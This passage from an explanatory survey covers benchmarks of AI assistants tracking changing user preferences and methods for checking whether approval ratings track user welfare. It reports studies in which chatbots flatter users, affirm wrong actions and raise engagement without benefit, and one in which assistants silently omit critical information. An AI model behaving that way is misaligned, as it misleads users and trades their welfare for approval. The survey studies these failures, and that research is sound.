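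*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested implied preference changes by simulating 360 users over six months, with histories averaging about 4,300 turns. A program tracks each user's preferences and the links between them, such as between diet and choice of restaurant. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five connected preferences. The user then mentions the event in a conversation without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may express them.

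One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she asks for emotional support and responds well to stories and imagery. During the autumn, events including a restaurant fire and a heritage award change the kind of support she wants. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and the outdated one is a story about her walking to City Hall. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips or sympathy.

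A fire or an award isn't an obvious reason for someone to start preferring plans to stories, so Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer the changes. They showed three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the event in months of conversation, and they chose among named preferences instead of full replies.

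The benchmark has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about a preference that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, with 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that all five models in a screening panel got wrong without the user's history. This filter removes cases where the reply most people would like is also the one this user wants. With a looser filter, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points, so the scores don't indicate how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

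All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. It accounted for 29.2% of their errors on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Accuracy was also 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. These effects are consistent but small. Failure to update explains only part of the difficulty, because about 71% of the wrong answers matched neither the user's old preference nor the new one, and the models also did badly on unchanged preferences.

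On another benchmark, Guo and colleagues found that 82.1% of Qwen's wrong answers returned an old preference when it answered freely, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list. If other models behave similarly, HorizonBench's multiple-choice questions may understate how often an assistant writing its own replies would fall back on outdated preferences.

Forgetting doesn't explain the result. When Li and colleagues used shorter histories and asked about preferences that the user had expressed within the past two weeks, the gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points. They also gave two more recent models different amounts of help on 200 questions:

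| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Notes taken from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests that the models' main difficulty was inferring the change. GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time with the extra sentence, so it also had trouble choosing a reply that fit a known preference.

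Replacing the conversation history with the ten turns that best matched the question's keywords lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A question can share few words with the event that affects its answer, as when a user who described a fire later asks for encouragement before a debate. When a user first mentions an event, an assistant would do better to work out which preferences it might change and store those as possibilities to check.

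### Acting on a stored preference

A correct and current preference can still lead to a bad answer. In the experiments in *Remembered as Brief*, 4–16% of answers left out a critical item when the memory contained nothing relevant. A stored preference for short answers led to further omissions, and 78–96% of the omissions came without warning to the user. The assistant let a preference about style affect which important information it included, though someone who likes brief answers presumably still wants to hear about a dangerous drug interaction.

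Whether an assistant acknowledges a change also doesn't reliably predict whether it will act on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged a correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged the correction in 84.0% and revised in 94.3%. A developer who wants to know whether updates work therefore has to check the assistant's next answer, not just whether it replied with something like "Got it, no more meat."

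The assistant must also decide whether a preference is relevant. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests a prompt that makes the model decide whether to apply or suppress each inferred preference before it writes an answer. For example, a user's love of steak is relevant to planning their own dinner but has little relevance to catering for a vegetarian friend.

### Learning from a few of the user's own choices

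Written notes suit preferences that people can describe, but some preferences show only in which answers a person picks. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a new person's choices from a small set of that person's earlier choices. The network takes these earlier choices as input, so it doesn't need retraining for each person.

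For each earlier choice between two answers, let φ be the difference between their features, such as warmth and accuracy, and let z be +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose. The network predicts

P(the person chooses the second of two new answers) = σ(m · Uφ_new)

where m is the average of z × φ over the examples and U is a fixed table of numbers learned from other people's choices. In effect, m summarises what the person tends to choose, and U translates that summary into how much they value each feature.

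A fixed translation can't be right for everyone, because the rate at which people pick their favoured answer levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose the two answers always differ by one unit on a single feature. Someone with a preference of strength 2 picks the favoured answer 88% of the time, which gives an average z of 0.76. At strength 4 they pick it 98% of the time, and the average is 0.96. Doubling the preference raises the average by only about a quarter, so a multiplier that correctly turns 0.76 into 2 turns 0.96 into about 2.5 instead of 4.

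Sun and colleagues prove that, in a network with one simplified attention layer, this error can persist even with unlimited examples. They present this as a limit of choice data in general. But if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the features vary enough, fitting that model directly to enough of the same choices would recover the person's weights. The choices therefore contain information about the strength of the preference that this network can't extract.

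They add response times, which *Time will tell* also uses to interpret noisy choices. In the psychological models they draw on, a person accumulates evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster decisions. In the simplest such model, dividing the average of z by the average response time gives a number proportional to the preference's strength. At strength 2, both averages might be 0.76, and at strength 4 they would be 0.96 and 0.48. The ratio therefore doubles from 1 to 2 when the strength doubles.

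The researchers report that the method better predicts simulated and real human decisions when preferences differ from those in training. Chat is less controlled, since a user may take longer because an answer is long or the phone rang. The method also weights old and new examples equally. If half the examples come from before a change of mind, the network will infer a blend of the old and new preferences, so the assistant still has to drop or discount the old examples.

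### Inferring a change that hasn't happened

An assistant that looks for implied changes in preferences will sometimes infer changes that haven't happened. If a user takes a demanding job and the assistant switches to curt summaries, the user may be annoyed to lose the long discussions they enjoyed. How often this would happen depends on how often events change preferences, which Li and colleagues collected data on to set up their simulation.

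In repeated surveys over 13 weeks, 160 people described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six preferences again in the next survey. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences.

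If two to five of six preferences change after 17.5% of events, each one changes after roughly 6–15% of events on average. An assistant that revised a related preference after every event would therefore usually be wrong. This estimate is rough because the count leaves out smaller and isolated changes but includes inconsistent ratings from people whose preferences stayed the same. It is also based on plans for the next two weeks, which mostly matter less than a diagnosis or a new career.

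HorizonBench can't show how well a model balances the two errors, because more than half of its questions concern preferences that did change. A model that revised too readily could do better on those questions and worse on the others. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found such an imbalance in a different setting. After the researchers withdrew some of the evidence for an answer, models in one test were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

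Assistants also mistake a single arrangement for a lasting preference. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), the assistant proposed a way of doing something, and the user either agreed explicitly or carried on with the task. The memory systems recorded the proposal as a general preference in 75% of cases after explicit agreement and 35% after the user carried on. One system, LangMem, did so in 77% of cases even when the user never took up the proposal. A later conversation would then seem to show a change of preference, even though the user never held the first one.

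Asking the user can prevent both errors. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) classifies the evidence for a preference as established, uncertain or revised. Depending on the evidence, the assistant can act on the preference, ask for missing information, check that the preference still holds, hedge, or change its behaviour.

Suppose an event gives a 10% chance that a particular preference has changed, and the user then makes a remark that is ten times as likely if the preference has changed as if it hasn't. The odds of a change rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. Either guess would now be wrong about half the time, so a short question is worthwhile. Before the remark, keeping the old preference would have been wrong only 10% of the time, and asking after every such event would soon become tiresome.

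An assistant should consider how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If a user mentions a possible diagnosis of coeliac disease, the assistant should leave gluten out of the next recipe even if the diagnosis is unlikely, and ask before making the change permanent. Even when the assistant knows what the user wants now, it is a separate question whether a later wish should override an earlier one.

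## How approval can stop tracking welfare

An assistant can follow every change in what a user wants and still leave them worse off if the causal link between approval and welfare is weak. Developers often know only that the two are correlated, for example that users who rate answers highly also tend to be doing well. Such a correlation can arise in several ways, and in some of them, training the system to raise approval would not improve welfare.

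### Why approval might predict welfare

If users who approved of an answer were more often doing well a month later, their approval may have directly contributed. Someone who likes an exercise plan is more likely to stick to it, so an assistant that makes a sound plan more appealing helps them.

Approval and welfare may instead share a cause. Suppose half of users bring easy problems and half bring hard ones. Of those with easy problems, 80% approve of the answer and 80% do well. Of those with hard problems, 40% approve and 40% do well. Suppose also that within each group, users who approve are no more likely to do well than users who don't. Overall, though, 67% of users who approve do well, compared with 50% of the rest. If a friendlier tone raised approval to 90% in both groups, the share of users doing well would stay at 60%.

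A shared cause of approval and welfare is useful if training can change it, as it can change accuracy. In the earlier example, for each point of approval gained, adding accuracy raises welfare by 1.33 points, adding warmth raises welfare by 0.75 points, and trading accuracy for warmth one for one lowers welfare by 1 point. The link between approval and welfare therefore depends on how the system raises approval.

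A correlation between approval and welfare can also come from who answers the survey. Suppose an assistant has 400 users. Half of them approve of it, and half of each group are doing well, so approval and welfare are unrelated. If 80 of the 100 users who approve but are doing badly come to blame the assistant and stop using it, a survey of the remaining users will find 83% of approvers doing well, compared with 50% of the others. Training on approval would not improve welfare, because the correlation exists only among the users who stayed.

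Heavy use of chatbots raises the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who assigned people to different ways of talking to a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The updated report found no significant effects of these conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. To estimate how use affects welfare, a developer has to change the system and see how users fare.

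### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart affects every imperfect proxy because high scores are partly luck. If the true quality of answers and the errors of raters follow bell curves of the same width, an answer rated two points above average can be expected to be only one point better than average. Choosing by rating still helps, but by less than the difference in ratings.

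In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it was reliable. A reward model might learn from answers of up to 300 words that longer ones are more useful, and then give higher scores to 3,000-word answers that nobody finishes. The learned rule may have been too simple from the start, or conditions may differ at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than higher up.

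*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the developer's action breaks the relationship between approval and welfare. Suppose accuracy increases both, and training makes every answer accurate. Users are better off, but the remaining differences in approval now come from other things, such as tone, so raising approval further may not help them. A developer can also raise ratings without affecting welfare, for example by having the assistant ask for five stars.

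The *adversarial* form involves other people with their own goals. In the best-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A developer who pays raters a bonus for agreeing with the majority has a similar problem, because raters may guess what others will choose instead of judging the answers.

All four can get worse while the reward model stays the same. When users in the earlier example stopped checking the assistant's answers, the welfare weights changed but the approval weights didn't. If warmth and accuracy vary independently and equally across answers, that change lowers the correlation between approval and welfare from 0.96 to 0.80. An answer two points above average in approval is then 1.6 points above average in welfare, down from 1.92, so the regressional loss grows.

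The other forms can worsen in similar ways. People may start to stop reading at shorter lengths, which brings the extremal problem closer. A friendly tone that was once harmless may start to lead users to talk to the system instead of their friends, and raters may get better at guessing the majority's choice. The last change might produce unusually high agreement between raters, but the other two could leave the approval data unchanged.

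### When the proxy is occasionally very wrong

Strict selection is most dangerous when a proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the model

proxy = goal + gap

and ask what happens to the goal when a developer keeps only options with higher and higher proxy scores. They mostly assume that the gap is independent of the goal. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rarer.

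If the proxy and the goal both follow bell curves, selecting more strictly on the proxy keeps producing options that score higher on the goal. Among the selected options, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, but very slowly.

When the gap between score and goal has heavier tails, selecting for higher scores can reverse the gain. In one case, the goal value lies between 0 and 1, and the gap follows a power law, so huge gaps are rare but not negligible. With the settings used in one graph, options that score above 1.01 have an average goal value of about 0.98. The average falls to 0.64 for options that score above 2 and to 0.50 for those above 100, which is no better than picking at random.

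This happens because a good option's advantage hardly matters at extreme scores. To score above 2, a perfect option needs a gap of more than 1 between its score and its true value. A worthless option needs a gap of more than 2, which is less than a fifth as likely. To score above 100, they need gaps of more than 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely. A score that high is therefore evidence of a huge gap, but little evidence that the option is good.

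A high overall correlation between the score and the goal gives limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. When the goal and the gap between score and goal both have power-law tails, the highest scores still identify the best options if the goal's tail is heavier, but if the gap's tail is heavier, higher scores among the top options go with lower values of the goal.

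If the gap is independent of the goal, selection does at least as well on average as a random choice, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In its main example, options with a low goal tend to have the largest gaps, as if the most harmful advice were also the most flattering. With one choice of tail and a threshold of 100, the average goal falls from 1 before selection to about 0.0001 among the options that pass, close to the minimum of zero.

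In that example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall even faster, so how errors relate to outcomes can matter as much as the size of the errors. If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the goal still rises even when they are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the gap.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user's tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The scoring rule exaggerates the difference, because it gives up to 100,000 points for an exact match with the user's taste and far fewer for a near miss. Neither paper estimates the tails for real approval and real welfare, so it is unclear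 how close current training comes to the point where the goal starts to fall.

### Approval over a month of conversations

Training data usually record a first impression. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how long such impressions last. The study recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

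Each person talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers created them by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activations at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Negative strengths made the model colder and more formal, and positive ones made it seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing personal interest. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

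After every conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly between the two, and the difference stayed stable over the month.

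Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. A developer using first-session ratings would still have correctly identified which kind of model people found more engaging, since the relationship-seeking versions remained ahead, but would have overestimated how much to sacrifice for that advantage. For example, an unrelated improvement worth a steady 7 points would have looked less valuable than relationship-seeking in the first session and more valuable by the twentieth.

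Appeal peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, below the most appealing dose.

People's desire to keep talking to the AI changed differently from how much they liked it. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, and it was higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 users. A developer who sees people returning more often therefore can't assume that they enjoy the conversations more.

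Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this benefit shrank with repetition.

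The link between raising approval this way and measured wellbeing was close to zero. A few minutes a day may have been too little to affect scores on such questionnaires. The researchers also gave the questionnaires only before and after the month, so the results can't show whether the link changed during it.

Familiarity can also increase approval. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which people found an AI tool more useful once they had got used to it, apparently because they had learned to customise it. Judging the tool by their first impressions would have underestimated its value.

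### Approval gained by agreeing with the user

Making a model warmer often makes it more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues observed this in the warmth study, and Kirk and colleagues' steering vector also increased sycophancy when applied strongly enough. Experiments on sycophancy show more directly how an answer can please a user without benefiting them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose actions the model endorsed rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They also felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point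 scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Some of these users may have been in the right, in which case apologising less did them no harm. Two further experiments avoided this problem by using dilemmas in which online readers had agreed that the person was at fault. Participants imagined themselves in that person's place, and the effects on their judgement were larger. But all three experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference could come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as approval.

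In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. They used a second AI step to remove any affirming language from the neutral model's answers. Participants assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

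Approval of the sycophantic model lasted throughout the three weeks. People found it more helpful than the neutral model, felt better after talking to it, and increasingly felt that it understood them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. In the month-long trial, by contrast, the relationship-seeking models lost much of their lead. Perhaps agreement about a new dilemma stays rewarding after a chatty personality has become tiresome, or perhaps 12 sessions were too few for the appeal to wear off. Either way, a developer can't correct for first impressions by lowering early ratings by the same amount for every kind of behaviour.

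People who used the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This result is exploratory and needs replication. Users of the sycophantic model spent no less time with other people, and emotional wellbeing did not differ between the two groups.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three models and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. They were more likely than the others to cite feeling understood, but no more likely to cite useful advice. Letting users choose a style may therefore favor flattery, as training on their ratings does.

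### Measured wellbeing and welfare

Ratings of engagement and liking record a reaction to the assistant. Wellbeing questionnaires come closer to welfare, but they record how people say they have been feeling. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines wellbeing more broadly, as how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. Its example is an athlete who suffers through training and is proud of the result. A measure of mood during training would count the training as a loss.

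Anderson and colleagues propose measuring outcomes days or weeks after a conversation, such as regret, progress towards goals and the accuracy of people's beliefs. These are better evidence of welfare than an immediate rating, but they are still proxies. A user may feel no regret because they never found out the advice was bad, or may make progress towards a goal that isn't good for them.

Lower satisfaction with friends is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the friendships have deteriorated or that people now expect more of them. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests higher expectations, because the drop in satisfaction was accompanied by a smaller difference between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other humans. Whether a person is worse off when only their expectations have risen depends partly on how one defines welfare.

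Ratings of individual answers also leave out what the person would have done without the AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used them mainly for productivity. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

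Participants knew how long they had given up AI, which may have influenced their reports. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, which suggests how the effect could arise. An assistant's answer may deserve a high rating for solving such a task, but the rating doesn't account for the conversation with a colleague that the user no longer needed.

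## Re-estimating the link between proxy and welfare from experiments

To find out how much a rise in approval affects welfare, a developer can change the assistant for a random half of its users and measure both. But approval takes seconds to record, while an effect on welfare may take months to appear. Online services have the same problem with slow outcomes such as subscription renewals. They run many randomised experiments, most lasting only days or weeks, and have developed methods for estimating long-term effects from short-term ones. AI developers could use these methods to estimate the link between approval and welfare and notice when it changes.

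### Predicting a slow outcome from quick measures

A surrogate is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome, and a surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, define it as

surrogate index = average long-term outcome of past users with the same short-term measures and background

The developer estimates the relation between the proxy and the long-term outcome from old records that include both, then uses it to predict the outcome for each user in a new experiment. The treated group gets the new version of the product and the control group keeps the old one. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

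Suppose an assistant helps people plan their exercise. In the old records, users who followed their plan for the first month scored 60 on a wellbeing questionnaire six months later, and the others scored 50. In a new experiment, 40% of the treated group and 30% of the control group follow their plans for the first month. The predicted average scores are 54 and 53, so the developer expects a gain of one point, five months before anyone can measure it.

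This prediction depends on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. If the new version also leads people to exercise alone instead of with friends, and this lowers the long-term outcome by two points, the true effect is a one-point loss instead of the predicted one-point gain. The index misses the reduction because it includes no measure of time with friends. Adding more short-term measures makes surrogacy more plausible, but the developer can't test the assumption directly.

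Comparability means that the short-term measures are related to the long-term outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. If following a plan raised the outcome by ten points in the old records but raises it by four in the new experiment, and the old records lead to an estimated gain of one point, the true gain is 0.4 points.

The treatment itself can also undermine comparability. Yang and colleagues give the example of newspaper sections that only the most dedicated subscribers read. Reading them predicts renewal, but if a discount draws less dedicated people to the same sections, it predicts renewal less well. Similarly, users who follow exercise plans may have been healthier to begin with, in which case persuading others to follow one would help less than we would expect from the old records.

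Yang and colleagues tested the method on about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, some of whom received a temporary discount. They used six months of revenue and reading habits to predict long-term revenue, then used those predictions to decide which subscribers should get the discount. The resulting rule performed about as well as one based on the actual long-term outcomes. Choosing between two versions is easier than measuring an effect, because the index can be wrong about the size of the difference as long as it identifies the better version for each kind of user.

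### How drift breaks comparability

A change to an assistant usually stays in place after the experiment ends, so its later effects depend on continued use as well as on the first few weeks. Huang, Wang and colleagues extend surrogates to this case in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023). They use data from the experiment to learn how people's behaviour in one period predicts their behaviour in the next, separately for the treated and control groups. They then apply each group's relation repeatedly to forecast later weeks. These forecasts require comparability to hold from one period to the next.

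The method was tested on two experiments with the search function of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. One added shortcuts to people's search history and lasted seven weeks. Using data from the first two weeks, the method predicted an effect for week seven that was about 5% too high. The other experiment displayed trending topics for 20 weeks. Its benefit showed no clear trend for seven weeks and then declined. Using data from the first eight to ten weeks, the method predicted a decline.

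Across both experiments, the forecasts had less systematic error than assuming that the early effect would continue. But they varied more, and their mean squared error, which counts both kinds of error, was higher in five of the six main comparisons. The method is therefore better at revealing a trend than at giving a precise figure for one experiment.

Huang and colleagues also propose a test of comparability. They match users from two different weeks who had the same treatment and the same short-term measures one period earlier, then compare their outcomes. If the relation hasn't changed, the outcomes should differ only by chance. In the WeChat data, about 7% of several thousand such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and the researchers found no strong evidence of a violation. However, 7% is more than chance would usually produce in that many independent tests, so the relation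 may have changed slightly. Some comparisons had few matched users and may be unreliable.

A less demanding condition, parallel trends, allows the relation to change as long as it changes equally in both groups. A holiday that makes everyone search more then has no effect on the difference between the groups. None of 20 tests on the WeChat experiments rejected this condition. Drift in the value of warmth wouldn't cancel out, because it would mainly affect the group with the warmer assistant.

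To see whether the tests can detect a real violation, the researchers simulated an event that strengthened the relation between short-term measures and outcome for one period, only in the treated group:

| Strength of the relation | Matched comparisons significant at 5% | p-value for parallel trends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4.6% | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 74.7% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 82.9% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 89.9% | below 0.001 |

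The direct test clearly detected the change when the relation became 1.5 times as strong, while the parallel trends test detected it only once the relation had doubled. The forecasts became more biased as the change grew. This change was the easiest kind to detect because it was sudden and happened in a period whose outcomes were already known. If the relation changes after the last recorded outcome, neither test can detect even a large change until new outcomes arrive.

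### Separating true effects from shared noise

The developer can also treat each past experiment as one data point. They record its effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, then measure how the two effects vary together across experiments. Within each experiment, randomisation balances the groups on user differences, such as how hard their problems are, except for differences due to chance.

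But chance matters a great deal, because an experiment measures both effects on the same people. If the treated group happens to include more cheerful users, its approval and wellbeing will both look higher, even if the new version does nothing. Over many experiments, these chance differences create a correlation between the measured effects that doesn't come from the true effects.

Suppose the measured effects on proxy and outcome have a covariance of 5 across experiments, and those on the proxy have a variance of 10. The naive slope is 5/10 = 0.5, which suggests that a change raising the proxy by one point raises the outcome by half a point. But noise contributes 3 to the covariance and 4 to the variance. The corrected slope is

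(5 − 3) / (10 − 4) = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

so the naive figure overstates the link by half. Running more experiments of the same size would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If each experiment had ten times as many users, noise would contribute 0.3 and 0.4, and the naive slope would be 2.3/6.4, or about 0.36.

The developer can estimate the noise from differences between users within each group, which show how much two random groups would differ by chance. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses these noise estimates in a two-layer model. In the first layer, each experiment's true effects on the proxies and the outcome are drawn from a shared bell-shaped distribution. The second layer adds noise with known variances and covariances. Fitting the model to past experiments gives the covariance of the true effects. In one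 of the paper's simulated examples, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2 and the noise had a correlation of 0.7. If the noise had twice the variance of the true effects, the measured effects would have a correlation of about 0.53.

The corrected slope relates true effects on the proxy to true effects on the outcome. To predict the outcome of a new experiment from its measured effect on the proxy, the developer also has to allow for the noise in that measurement. If the new experiment is as noisy as the old ones, each measured point on the proxy predicts 2/10 = 0.2 points on the outcome. This figure rises towards 0.33 as the new experiment gets larger.

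### Weighting several proxies

Tripuraneni and colleagues judge a proxy by how well its measured effect tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = correlation of the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose reported progress towards a goal has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, but nine times as much noise as true variation. Clicks have a true correlation of 0.4, with equal amounts of noise and true variation. Reported progress then has a quality of 0.25 and clicks have a quality of 0.28, so clicks are slightly more useful. With ten times as many users, the qualities rise to 0.58 for reported progress and 0.38 for clicks, so reported progress is clearly better.

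This trade-off is common in practice. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Measures that more often showed a significant effect tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome. The outcome's own short-term value correlated best but showed significant effects least often.

A weighted average of proxies can do better than any one of them. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the average's quality, the way an investor balances return against risk. Two proxies that nearly always move together don't both get a large weight, because the second adds little information.

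In a test on 307 experiments with a recommendation system, the weighted proxy had a quality of 0.30, using weights learned from other experiments in the set. An earlier way of choosing weights gave 0.28, and the best single proxy had a quality of 0.26. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, a quality of 0.30 means the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time. Many of the errors would involve changes that hardly matter, but a developer still couldn't rely on this proxy to judge a single change.

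### Combining the proxy with the outcome itself

Sometimes the developer can measure the long-term outcome in every experiment, but the effects are usually too small to stand out from the noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper from Netflix, shows how to combine the two. A north star is a company's term for the outcome it ultimately wants to improve. The blended measure is

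a × measured effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × measured effect on the outcome

and the company launches a change if the result is significantly above zero. For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

[T + (1 + z²) × N]⁻¹ × c

where T is the covariance matrix of the true effects, N is that of the noise, and c lists the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the outcome. The number z is the threshold for significance. Noise shrinks as experiments grow, so the weight moves from the proxy to the outcome.

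In one of Chou's simulations, the true effects have a correlation of 0.8. If both effects are rescaled to have the same true variation, the formula gives the proxy 99% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users, 56% when it has 20,000, and 20% when it has 100,000. A developer that surveys a sample of users about their wellbeing in every experiment could use the same rule, relying mostly on approval in small tests and on the survey in large ones.

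Chou also shows that a company should run more, smaller experiments when its proxy is good and fewer, larger ones when its proxy is poor. If the link drifts, a proxy that was good last year may no longer justify small experiments.

### Finding past experiments that resemble the new one

A single slope for all experiments hides differences between kinds of change. In the earlier example, a point of approval gained by adding accuracy brings 1.33 points of welfare, and a point gained by adding warmth brings 0.75. If most past experiments improved accuracy, their slope would overestimate the welfare gain from a new change in tone.

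Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, address this by matching each new experiment to completed ones whose early effects followed a similar path. They fit a regression to the matches that predicts the long-term effect from the early effects, then apply it to the new experiment. They developed the method with data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, predicting the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days.

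The method doesn't require surrogacy, because the long-term effects in the reservoir already include any that bypass the short-term measures. It also relaxes comparability, since only the matched experiments have to resemble the new one. If enthusiasm started high and then faded in similar experiments, as approval of the relationship-seeking chatbots did, the prediction will reflect that. The method uses only group averages, so a developer wouldn't have to keep sensitive records about individual users' wellbeing.

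But each experiment becomes a single data point, so a regression on 20 daily effects needs at least 20 experiments and usually far more, although the developer can use fewer days. Hartog and colleagues also predict later effects on the same measure, such as using the effect on orders in the first weeks to predict the effect on orders from day 55. Predicting an effect on wellbeing from early effects on approval is harder, because changes in warmth and accuracy could have the same effect on early approval but different effects on people's lives.

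Matching on early approval also can't detect drift that leaves approval unchanged, as when users stop checking the assistant's answers. The closest matches might all come from the period when users still checked and mistakes did less harm. Hartog and colleagues suggest that companies could also match on other details, such as region or target population. A developer worried about drift could add the date and the kind of change.

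### Groups in which the proxy misleads

Even if the link is positive on average, a change that raises approval may harm some groups of users. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a check for this. It gives each proxy a reliability score between 0 and 1:

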